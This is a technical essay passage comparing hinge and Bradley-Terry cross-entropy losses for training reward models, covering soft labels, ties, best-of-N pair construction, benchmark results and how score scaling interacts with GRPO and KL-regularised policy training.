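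Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how much damage a single comparison can do, using three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The thousand comparisons estimate the first gap to within about 0.07. The single comparison favors the first response with probability 0.73, which sends the other estimated gap to plus infinity. With probability 0.27 it favors the third response, which sends that gap to minus infinity, and the policy learns to produce the third response even though its true score is 0.

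Hinge loss would stop this gap at m, but it would still rank the third response first after a wrong vote. The pair with 1,000 votes would also end up with a gap of m, so the scores wouldn't show that one comparison is far better supported than the other.

The best reply to this objection is that a real network uses the same weights for all pairs, so votes on similar pairs work like repeated votes on one pair. If raters choose the shorter of two correct answers 70% of the time, and the network sees nothing else that explains their choices, the score gap settles near the log-odds of 70%. This works until the network starts to memorise individual pairs. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model's loss on test data can start rising after one pass through the training set.

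Stopping at that point is the simplest remedy. But the gap on a memorised pair grows with the logarithm of training time, so its size depends partly on when training stopped rather than on how many people agreed.

Label smoothing gives the gap a finite target. If training treats each label as 90% certain, agreement of 55%, 75% and 95% leads to gaps of 0.16, 0.85 and 1.82. Smoothing compresses the scale, but stronger preferences still get larger gaps, unlike with hinge loss. However, it treats the labels of obvious and doubtful pairs as equally uncertain. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smoothed baseline had higher average accuracy than plain Bradley-Terry with 400,000 training pairs but lower accuracy with 40,000.

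Zhu and colleagues' own remedy is to soften the labels pair by pair, updating them with the model's predictions after each pass through the data. When a pair has many votes, the gap between its scores quickly becomes accurate, so its label ends up near the true probability. The scores for a pair with one vote are still nearly tied, so its label softens before it does much harm.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) changes the loss instead, adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty whose pull grows in inverse proportion to the distance between the predicted probability and 1. The loss is then always lowest at a finite score gap. The penalty limits overconfidence, but it can't recover the level of agreement, which a single vote doesn't record.

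### Soft labels and graded labels

Better labels can supply the missing information. A soft label z is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of raters who preferred the first response, and the loss becomes

−z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ).

This is the same formula as for a divided vote, so the gap settles at log(z/(1 − z)) even if the pair appears only once.

Liu and colleagues, in their work on ordinal feedback, suggest a way to get such numbers from ordinary annotators. The instructions would define "slightly better" as meaning that 75% of the population would prefer that response, and training would use 0.75 as the label. Individual annotators may misjudge the percentage, as long as their errors average out. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds,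 and the ox weighed 1,198. The errors would not average out if annotators shared a bias, such as overestimating how many people agree with them.

To test graded labels, Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated population. They converted its score gaps into probabilities and trained small reward models on the exact probabilities or on rounded versions with five, three or two levels. The rounding was random but preserved each probability on average. With three levels, a probability of 0.8 became a tie (0.5) 40% of the time and a clear win (1) 60% of the time.

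With cross-entropy, replacing two-level labels with exact probabilities raised accuracy on RewardBench by 5.3 points for a Llama model and 4.6 points for a Gemma model. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset rose by half a point or less. Five-level labels produced most of the gain. The simulation suits cross-entropy unusually well, because probabilities calculated from score gaps fit the Bradley-Terry model by construction.

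Soft labels don't rescue hinge loss. Liu and colleagues extend it to

z·max(0, m − Δ) + (1 − z)·max(0, m + Δ),

which is again the formula for a divided vote. The gap settles at m for a label of 0.55 and for a label of 0.95. Finer labels did help their hinge-trained Llama model, by 2.2 points, probably because they contain less random noise. But they can't make its ideal gap depend on the strength of the preference.

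In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how well the scores record preference strength by calculating each model's cross-entropy against the simulated population's exact probabilities. With exact labels, the Llama model trained with cross-entropy had a loss of 0.571 and the one trained with hinge had 0.603, so the hinge scores reflected the strength of the population's preferences less accurately. The two models ranked held-out pairs almost equally well, at 93.8% and 93.6%. Part of the difference in loss may come from scale, since the hinge scores used a margin of 2 and were not rescaled to act as log-odds.

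### Ties

Two equally good responses should get the same score. If annotators must pick a winner and each pair gets one vote, the Bradley-Terry loss still pushes their scores apart, in favor of whichever response the annotator happened to pick. Many developers avoid this by discarding ties, but then the data has no examples of responses that should get equal scores.

The Rao-Kupper model of 1967, also known as Bradley-Terry with ties, adds a parameter λ of at least 1. The first response wins with probability σ(Δ − log λ), the second wins with probability σ(−Δ − log λ), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With λ = 3, equally good responses tie half the time. When the score gap Δ is 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, loses 4% and ties 25%.

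The loss for a clear win is therefore −log σ(Δ − log λ), which is the additive-margin loss with m = log λ. The difference is that a pair labelled as a tie has its lowest loss at Δ = 0, so training pulls its scores together. The additive margin can therefore be read as the score lead at which half of raters would call a response the winner.

Liu and colleagues consider the extra parameter unnecessary. Training the policy requires only a score, so the reward model doesn't have to predict how often people will call a tie, and five-level labels would require still more parameters. They give ties a soft label of 0.5, which also puts the lowest cross-entropy loss at a gap of zero. With hinge loss, a label of 0.5 makes the loss flat between −m and m, so equal scores get the same loss as a gap of almost m.

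They trained models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. The results show how far scores can drift from log-odds when the training data contains no ties.

| Share of ties | Llama: loss against true probabilities | Llama: accuracy on held-out pairs | Gemma: loss against true probabilities | Gemma: accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 92.2% | 6.48 | 93.6% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 93.4% | 0.60 | 94.7% |
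| 50% | 0.42 | 93.4% | 0.58 | 95.3% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 92.7% | 0.61 | 95.2% |

A model that assigned a 50% probability to each response in every pair would have a loss of 0.693. When trained without ties, both models had a higher loss than that, and Gemma's was much higher, even though they ranked more than 92% of held-out pairs correctly. Their scores ordered responses well but could not be read as log-odds. Making a quarter of the training pairs ties fixed most of this problem. The effect on RewardBench accuracy was small and inconsistent, so the main reason to include ties is their effect on the size of the scores.

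Allowing for ties doesn't restrain the score gaps on easy pairs. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for generated video with this kind of loss. Some pairs compared a real video with a generated one, and the loss kept widening the gaps on those pairs. They report that the model came to rely on superficial artefacts and grew less sensitive to fine differences between two generated videos. To address this, they stopped the gradient on easy pairs once the gap exceeded the running average for hard pairs, which adds a hinge-like cutoff to cross-entropy.

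### How the pairs were drawn

Even with perfect labels, the log-odds may reflect how developers assembled the dataset. In best-of-N sampling, a common method, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best as the preferred one, and the developers pair it with a rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what Bradley-Terry training learns from such pairs when the judge never makes a mistake.

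The clearest case draws the rejected response independently from the same model. It can then happen to be better than the preferred one, so the same two responses appear in both orders. The learned score of a response y is

log [P_best(y)/P_base(y)] + constant,

where P_best is the probability that y is the best of N samples and P_base is the probability of drawing it in a single sample. Let F be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. If there are many possible responses, each with a small probability, the score is approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant.

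For a response at the 90th percentile of quality and another at the 50th, the gap is (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.5).

| N | Score gap | Implied preference for the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 16 | 8.82 | over 99.9% |

The responses and the judge are the same in every row, so the fifteenfold growth in the gap comes only from changing N. The mix of candidates also matters. With N = 4, suppose the developers add enough middling responses to move the weaker answer from the 50th to the 20th percentile, while the better one stays at the 90th. The gap rises from 1.76 to 4.51, although neither answer has changed. These log-odds measure how much of the candidate pool lies between two responses, not how many people prefer one to the other.

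Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned scores still rank responses correctly in this case. They also argue that the effect can be useful, because wider gaps are easier to learn from few labels. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. But a large N leaves few comparisons between middling responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

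Developers can also choose the candidates to suit the task. For a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues got the clearest improvement by adding candidates near the bottom of the quality range, which put more responses between harmful answers and acceptable ones. Adding candidates near the top substantially reduced accuracy.

Most developers choose the rejected response from the same N candidates as the preferred one, either at random or by taking the worst. With a perfect judge, the preferred response is then always better and no pair appears in both orders, so the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum at finite scores unless something limits them. If the scores are bounded, the gaps between them approach those of the independent case as N grows.

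Cross-entropy loses most of its theoretical advantage on such data, because there is no disagreement for its scores to record and plain hinge loss is consistent when labels contain no noise. The advantage is greatest for randomly drawn pairs with several votes each. A developer who wants scores to mean log-odds can collect a small set of such pairs and check whether the higher-scored response wins about 75% of the time when the gap is 1.1. If it wins less often, dividing all the scores by a constant may correct the scale without changing the ranking.

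## Which loss ranks responses more accurately

In theory, plain hinge loss can give responses the same score when annotators disagree, and it is as sound as cross-entropy when labels are clean. Neither result shows how a large network will rank responses after a short training run. For *Skywork-Reward*, published in October 2024, Liu and colleagues used eight losses to train reward models from Gemma-2-27B, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model.

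### Eight losses on the same data

Every version was trained for two epochs on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets and tested on RewardBench, whose average gives equal weight to four categories. One of them, Chat Hard, contains adversarial pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
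| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Pairwise hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Single-item cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

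"Hinge versus cross-entropy" can refer to two comparisons with opposite results. Hinge loss scores 5.7 points higher than the last row of the original table, which is labeled only "cross-entropy". But it scores half a point lower than Bradley-Terry, which is also cross-entropy, applied to score gaps. Only the comparison with Bradley-Terry isolates the shape of the loss, because both of those losses train on pairs. Liu and colleagues didn't test single-item hinge.

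The other losses also change how strongly each pair affects training. Margin mean squared error, (Δ − m)², penalises the model for separating an easy pair by more than m. It had the lowest Chat score of any pairwise loss. Focal loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by (1 − σ(Δ))^γ, which gradually shrinks the contribution of easy pairs, whereas hinge loss sets it to zero once the gap reaches the margin.

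Tempered log does nearly the opposite of focal loss. Its push is σ(Δ)^(1−t) × σ(−Δ), with t negative. If t is −1, a pair with a gap of −2 gets a push of 0.013, compared with 0.125 for a tie, so the pairs that the model ranks worst have little effect on training. This may be why tempered log had the best Chat score of all eight losses and the worst Chat Hard score of the seven pairwise ones.

### Why pairing matters more than the shape of the loss

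Single-item cross-entropy scored 6.2 points below Bradley-Terry, mostly because of its lower Chat score. One likely reason is that a response's label depends on the other responses to the same prompt. In most of the Skywork data, the preferred and rejected responses are the highest-rated and lowest-rated of five written by a language model. A decent answer is therefore labeled "good" if the other four are poor and "bad" if they are excellent. In single-item training, the reward model has to predict that label without seeing the other answers.

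Safety labels are more stable because the preferred response is a refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones, whatever the other response is. Single-item cross-entropy had the highest Safety score of the eight losses, at 94.0%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse a related problem mathematically. They assume that each response's numerical rating is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy question are rated 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard one are rated 4 and 3. A model that predicts each rating separately has to account for the five-point difference between the questions. Predicting the difference within each question avoids this, because subtraction removes the prompt's part and leaves a difference of 1 for both questions.

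When training selects from a finite set of scoring functions, the error bound for predicting single ratings contains a term that more data can't remove, unlike the bound for predicting differences. For linear models, though, neither method is always more accurate. Subtraction discards information, and if the responses to each prompt are very similar, their differences show little about what makes a response good. Predicting single ratings can then be more accurate, provided the prompt's own effect is small.

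Lee and colleagues study squared losses and numerical ratings, so their theorems don't directly cover the Skywork experiment. They also cite a study of mathematical reasoning in which pairwise training beat single-item regression, and work on learning rewards in Atari games in which neither was consistently better.

### How much half a point is worth

Hinge trails Bradley-Terry by 0.5 points in the RewardBench average, and about six pairs in the Chat category account for 0.4 of those points. Chat has 358 pairs, so hinge's 1.7-point deficit there amounts to about six pairs, and each category counts for a quarter of the average.

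*Skywork-Reward* reports no repeated runs, but its table gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary for reasons other than the choice of loss. The temperature version, −log σ(Δ/T), is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the scores divided by T. Multiplying every score by T gives back the original loss and the same ranking, so T can affect the results only through weight decay, the learning rate and the length of training. Yet this version scored 1.5 points lower on Chat than the ordinary loss, a drop almost as large as hinge's.

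In separate work on ordinal feedback, Liu, Pan and colleagues ran cross-entropy training five times per setting. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of RewardBench accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 0.2 to 1.1 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. If a 27-billion-parameter model varies as much as that Gemma, another random seed could reverse the order of hinge and Bradley-Terry. Their Llama trained with hinge loss and a tuned margin also scored lower than the one trained with cross-entropy, but by only 0.2 points on held-out pairs, less than the 0.4-point standard deviation of the cross-entropy runs.

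The Skywork comparison also has a tuning problem. The researchers give the weight decay (0.001) and the learning rate (one millionth), but they don't give the margin m in their description of the losses or their results. They don't mention tuning the settings separately for each loss, so those used may have suited Bradley-Terry better.

After the models were published, the RewardBench team also warned that about 5,000 training prompts might match prompts in the benchmark. Any overlap was the same for all eight losses, so it didn't necessarily favour any of them. But when the Skywork researchers removed those pairs and retrained the Bradley-Terry model with early stopping on a small validation set, its average rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. Reasoning gained 2.0 points and Chat Hard lost 1.5. The average changed by 0.5 points, as much as it had when they switched from hinge to Bradley-Terry.

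Larger changes to the data had much larger effects. The same Gemma model scored 88.1% after training on an older collection of 700,000 pairs, 5.7 points below the version trained on the curated 80,000. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from improving the pairs than from changing the pairwise loss.

A high RewardBench score may not carry over to other tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, compares published results for many reward models, including two 27-billion-parameter models trained with Bradley-Terry loss.

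| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |

PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, and RMB is another reward-model benchmark. The Skywork model leads by 12 points on RewardBench but trails by 10 or more on both PPE tests. These two models were trained with the same loss, and their ranking still reverses by this much between benchmarks, so a half-point difference on one benchmark is weak evidence for choosing one loss over another.

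### Comparisons from 2026

The same February 2026 paper trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on role-play conversations and tested it on 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The paper's "margin" baseline is the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparison doesn't test hinge loss.

| Training method | Pair accuracy, role-play data only | Pair accuracy, with general data added |
|---|---|---|
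| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry | 71.0 | 75.3 |
| Ordinal model | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 72.1 | 75.8 |

The ordinal model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the preferred response has the higher rating. The weighted version takes its weights from experts' labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which plain Bradley-Terry does not use, so its gains of 0.6 and 1.5 points may come from the extra labels rather than the form of the loss. In a separate test with a 32-billion-parameter model, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that replacing the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across benchmarks.

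Afsharrad and colleagues compared six losses for graded preferences in March 2026. Their framework allows a hinge penalty, but they tested only logistic ones. Their results do show that the choice of base model can change which loss scores higher. After training on HelpSteer2, Llama scored 80.2% on RewardBench with an additive margin and 75.7% with a weighted loss, while Mistral scored 74.9% with the additive margin and 80.0% with the weighted loss. An experiment with one base model, like the Skywork comparison, can't rule out a similar reversal for hinge and Bradley-Terry.

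Afsharrad and colleagues' best method treats the grades as ordered categories and learns the score-gap thresholds that separate one grade from the next. With Llama and HelpSteer2, its average accuracy was 84.3%. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the wrong response led by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 under plain Bradley-Terry. They read this as a sign that its mistakes are less severe. But the method also penalises large thresholds, which may shrink all its scores, so the two gaps aren't necessarily comparable.

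No one seems to have published a comparison of pairwise hinge with Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, or on a similar recent test. The Skywork table from 2024 remains the main evidence for large reward models.

### Hinge loss without a separate reward model

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy acts as its own reward model. A response's score is β·log(π/π_ref), where π is its probability under the policy, π_ref is its probability under the frozen starting model and β is a constant. Standard DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between two responses' scores. Hinge loss can replace it, and SLiC-HF, a method Yao Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, already included a hinge-type loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization*, a 2024 analysis, places the losses used by both methods in one convex family, and finds that different losses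 in the family can reach similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the starting model once each is tuned.

In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) tested several such losses on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. A GPT-4 model judged the Qwen model's answers to 805 prompts against those of an older OpenAI model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

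| Method | Form of the loss | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 32.92 | 16.39 |
| DPO | Pairwise cross-entropy | 34.41 | 15.02 |
| DPO-hinge | Pairwise hinge | 34.60 | 16.37 |
| APO-zero | Plain sigmoid on each response | 34.02 | 15.68 |
| APO-hinge-zero | Single-item hinge | 36.02 | 17.07 |
| APO-hinge-Softplus | Single-item cross-entropy with an additive margin | 34.10 | 12.67 |

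The standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the 0.2-point difference in win rate between DPO and DPO-hinge is negligible. The gain of 2.0 points from APO-zero to APO-hinge-zero is larger, but APO-zero's loss is a sigmoid with no logarithm, so it isn't cross-entropy. The last row is closer to a fair comparison, because log(1 + e^(m−z)) equals −log σ(z − m), the additive-margin loss. Hinge beat it by 1.9 points, and by 4.4 points after the length correction. However, Yao and colleagues say they set β too high for that version, and they did little tuning of their new methods.

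Yao and colleagues suggest that hinge loss reduces the tendency to write longer answers because easy pairs, many of which favour the longer answer, soon reach the margin and stop affecting training. But with m = 1 and β = 0.1, a response's gradient stops only when the response is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more or less likely than under the starting model. They report that few responses reached this point, so most stayed on the linear part of the hinge throughout training. The improvement may be real, but the cutoff probably didn't cause it. The study measures the quality of the policy's answers, which is only indirect evidence of how accurately a loss ranks them.

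### What a decisive experiment would need

A better test would train the same network on the same data with all four combinations of loss (hinge or cross-entropy) and input (pairs or single items). The two pairwise combinations could use the objective in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), which is based on the difference between two rewards and leaves the choice of loss open.

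The number of training runs needed depends on how much accuracy varies between seeds. Each loss needs about 3 runs if the standard deviation is 0.3 points, and about 39 if it is 1.1, for a true difference of half a point to equal two standard errors. Small models would make this practical, though the comparison would need at least two base models.

Researchers should tune the margin m together with weight decay and the learning rate in the hinge runs, because these settings can substitute for one another. They should give cross-entropy an equal tuning budget, perhaps including a temperature. Otherwise the experiment would compare how well they tuned each loss.

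The experiment should include clean labels, random flips and labels drawn from realistic vote shares, because random flips alone are not an adequate test of label noise. With three responses and equal numbers of votes on every pair, the scores that minimise hinge loss still put the responses in the right order, each a full margin apart, if fewer than a third of the labels on each pair are wrong. Ties arise when disagreement is concentrated on close pairs, as it usually is among people. If the theoretical objection to hinge loss matters in practice, hinge should match Bradley-Terry on clean labels and fall behind when close pairs have divided votes.

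Afsharrad and colleagues have already run part of such a test on their ordinal method. Replacing 25% of its labels at random left accuracy about the same. Shifting every label by one grade also made little difference, with RewardBench averages between 80.8% and 84.6%, because the learned thresholds could adjust to the shift, which a fixed hinge margin cannot do.

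## How score gaps affect the training of the policy

Reward models trained with hinge loss and Bradley-Terry loss rank responses about equally well, but they can space the scores very differently. Whether the spacing affects the policy depends on the training method. Some methods use the full size of a score gap, some use only its size relative to the other gaps for the same prompt, and some use only the order of the scores.

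### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, described earlier as a way to build preference pairs, can also be used to choose the response a user sees. It returns the highest-scoring of n responses and requires no policy training. Doubling every score, or compressing the scores into a narrow range without reordering them, doesn't change which response is chosen. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its scores.

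The choice of loss can therefore affect best-of-n only by changing the order of the responses or by creating ties. The ties that Gao and Zhou derived for hinge loss could matter here, because when responses tie for the highest score, the choice between them is random.

### GRPO keeps the shape and discards the scale

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is now one of the most common algorithms for training language models with rewards. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

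Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The group mean is the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies all the scores but preserves their relative spacing. The table shows the results for five groups of four responses.

| Scores | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, −1 | 1.87 | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 |
| 8, 2, 0, −2 | 3.74 | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 |
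| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 10, 10, −10, −10 | 10 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.0087 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The first group could come from a reward model trained with cross-entropy, which can score one outstanding response far above the rest. The third is a simplified version of hinge-trained scores that have gathered at the margin. Even after the division, the policy learns different things from the two groups. With the first, it learns to produce the best response more often and gets no push towards or away from the second-best, whereas with the third it learns to produce both equally.

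GRPO's normalization removes the size of the margin. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on the fraction of responses that get each one. Scores of ±1 and ±10 therefore have the same effect. If one response in a group of eight scores high and the other seven score low, the advantages are 2.65 and −0.38 whatever the gap. In a group of two responses with different scores, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so GRPO uses only the order of the scores.

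### Near-ties and noise

In the last row of the table, one response scores 0.02 lower than the other three, and the policy gets the same update against it as if it had scored 20 points lower. The squared advantages in a group of four always add up to 4 unless all the scores are equal, so GRPO updates the policy as strongly on a prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores as on one whose responses have very different scores.

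Exact ties have the opposite effect, because every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, as more groups became all correct or all wrong. Four scores of 1 produce no update, but lowering one of them to 0.98 is enough to produce a full update. A hinge-trained reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so bunched scores will usually differ slightly, and those small differences will be amplified. Clipping the scores at the margin, as Xu and Karamouzas did, would produce exact ties instead.

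Amplifying a small score gap helps if the gap reflects a real difference in quality and hurts if it is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the response's true quality plus random noise. GRPO gives the same weight to a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 2 and a prompt where it has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it accounts for about 0.25% of the variance in scores on the first prompt and 80% on the second.

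The same paper tested GRPO with and without the division, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a Bradley-Terry reward model. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Test | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 48.74 | 52.57 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 57.01 | 61.18 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 61.1 | 68.1 |

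The error ranges for creative writing barely overlap. In a second comparison, which also rewarded diverse responses, dropping the division raised the length-corrected win rate from 51.64% to 55.15% but lowered the creative writing score by 0.9 points. Dropping it had little effect on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker gave error-free rewards. This fits the noise explanation and suggests that the division is riskier with a reward model that gives good responses similar scores, since more of its groups will be near-ties.

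Image generators have the same problem. In *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reward models often gave almost identical scores to similar images for the same prompt. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient is then inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, and call the result an "illusory advantage". Their method has a second model compare every pair of images in the group, and uses each image's share of wins as its reward.

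If the comparisons are consistent, four images always get win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Neither the scale of the scores nor their relative spacing affects the advantages. But four nearly identical images get the same advantages as four very different ones, so the method works only if direct comparisons are more reliable than small differences in score. Wang and colleagues argue that they are, and report better images and less reward hacking.

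### Algorithms that keep the scale

The Dr. GRPO variant drops the division. The scores 4, 1, 0 and −1 then have advantages of 3, 0, −1 and −2, while the near-tied group has advantages of 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 and −0.015. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this comparison multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantages by J/(J − 1), where J is the number of responses. With four responses, the factor is 4/3.

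Without the division, prompts with wide score gaps influence the policy more than prompts with narrow ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect of the division for rewards of 0 and 1. If p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, maximises the average of p. With large groups, GRPO, which keeps it, maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), which has a slope of 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore gives a small improvement in p a weight of 2 on a prompt with a 50% success rate, but about 7 at 2% or 98%. Hinge-like scores of −1 and +1 would behave the same way, with p as the share of responses that score +1.

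The division can also erase the strength of preference that cross-entropy records. For example, the earlier policy had to joke everywhere or nowhere, and the Bradley-Terry gaps were 0.20 in favor of joking on each of two prompts and 2.94 against it on a third. Suppose half of the sampled responses to each prompt contain a joke, and nothing else affects their scores. Without the division, the policy learns not to joke, as before. With it, joking has an advantage of +1 on two prompts and −1 on the third, so the policy learns to joke, as it would with hinge loss.

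Real responses also differ in other ways, which reduces the problem. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, the three gaps after division are about 0.20, 0.20 and 1.65, and the policy again learns not to joke. So GRPO loses the strength of a preference mainly on prompts where one feature explains most of the variation in the scores.

Even without the division, doubling every score may change very little. Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If all the scores double, the gradients from the reward double too, and Adam cancels most of the change. Adam can't cancel differences in scale between prompts, because it keeps one running estimate of gradient size per parameter, shared across all prompts.

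### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the main reason that the overall scale of the scores can matter. For one prompt, the policy π maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this gives

β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), with π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β).

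Only the ratio r/β appears in this formula, so doubling every score gap has the same effect as halving β. If a larger hinge margin doubles all the scores, doubling β restores the original optimum. The table shows the optimal probabilities for four responses that start out equally likely.

| Scores | β | Optimal probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 69.4, 15.5, 9.4, 5.7 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 36.6, 36.6, 13.4, 13.4 |
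| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2 | 44.0, 44.0, 6.0, 6.0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 44.0, 44.0, 6.0, 6.0 |

No value of β makes the hinge-like scores favour the first response over the second. Tuning β can correct the overall scale of a reward model's scores, but it can't change the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

GRPO changes this arithmetic because it divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but usually not the KL penalty. This is roughly the same as multiplying β by the standard deviation. For the near-tied group, whose standard deviation is 0.0087, the division makes the penalty about 115 times weaker relative to the score gaps. Doubling all the scores no longer affects the balance between reward and penalty, but the penalty constrains the policy least on the prompts where the score gaps are smallest.

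The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough. With β at 0.05, the software default that Razin and colleagues used, a score gap of 1.10, which corresponds to 75% agreement among raters, would multiply the better response's relative odds by about 3.5 billion. Developers usually stop before that point, after a few passes through the prompts, so the speed of learning matters more than the final optimum.

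### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues analyse this speed using reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the responses that the current policy produces for one prompt. It also equals half the average squared score gap between two independently sampled responses:

Var[r(y)] = ½·E[(r(y) − r(y′))²].

If the policy produces the four responses in each group equally often, the reward variance is 3.5 for scores of 4, 1, 0 and −1. It is 1 for the hinge-like scores and 0.000075 for the near-tied group.

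Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A ten-point gap between polite and abusive answers adds nothing to the variance if the policy never writes abusive ones. A reward model can therefore have wide score gaps on a benchmark and still barely separate the responses the policy writes during training.

Their main theorem concerns the time the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount. This time is at least a constant multiplied by

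(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The bound holds for any reward function used to measure progress, including the true quality of the responses, with or without a KL penalty. The constant depends on response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters.

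The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small when the policy's probabilities come from a softmax, as in language models. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the policy can't leave the flat region quickly. The theorem only gives a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

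A second theorem compares two reward models for training a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for each response. The first ranks every pair correctly but gives almost the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second scores one good response far above the rest and ranks nearly all the remaining pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%, but the policy still learns quickly because it only has to find that one response. The training time is at most proportional to 1 divided by that response's initial probability.

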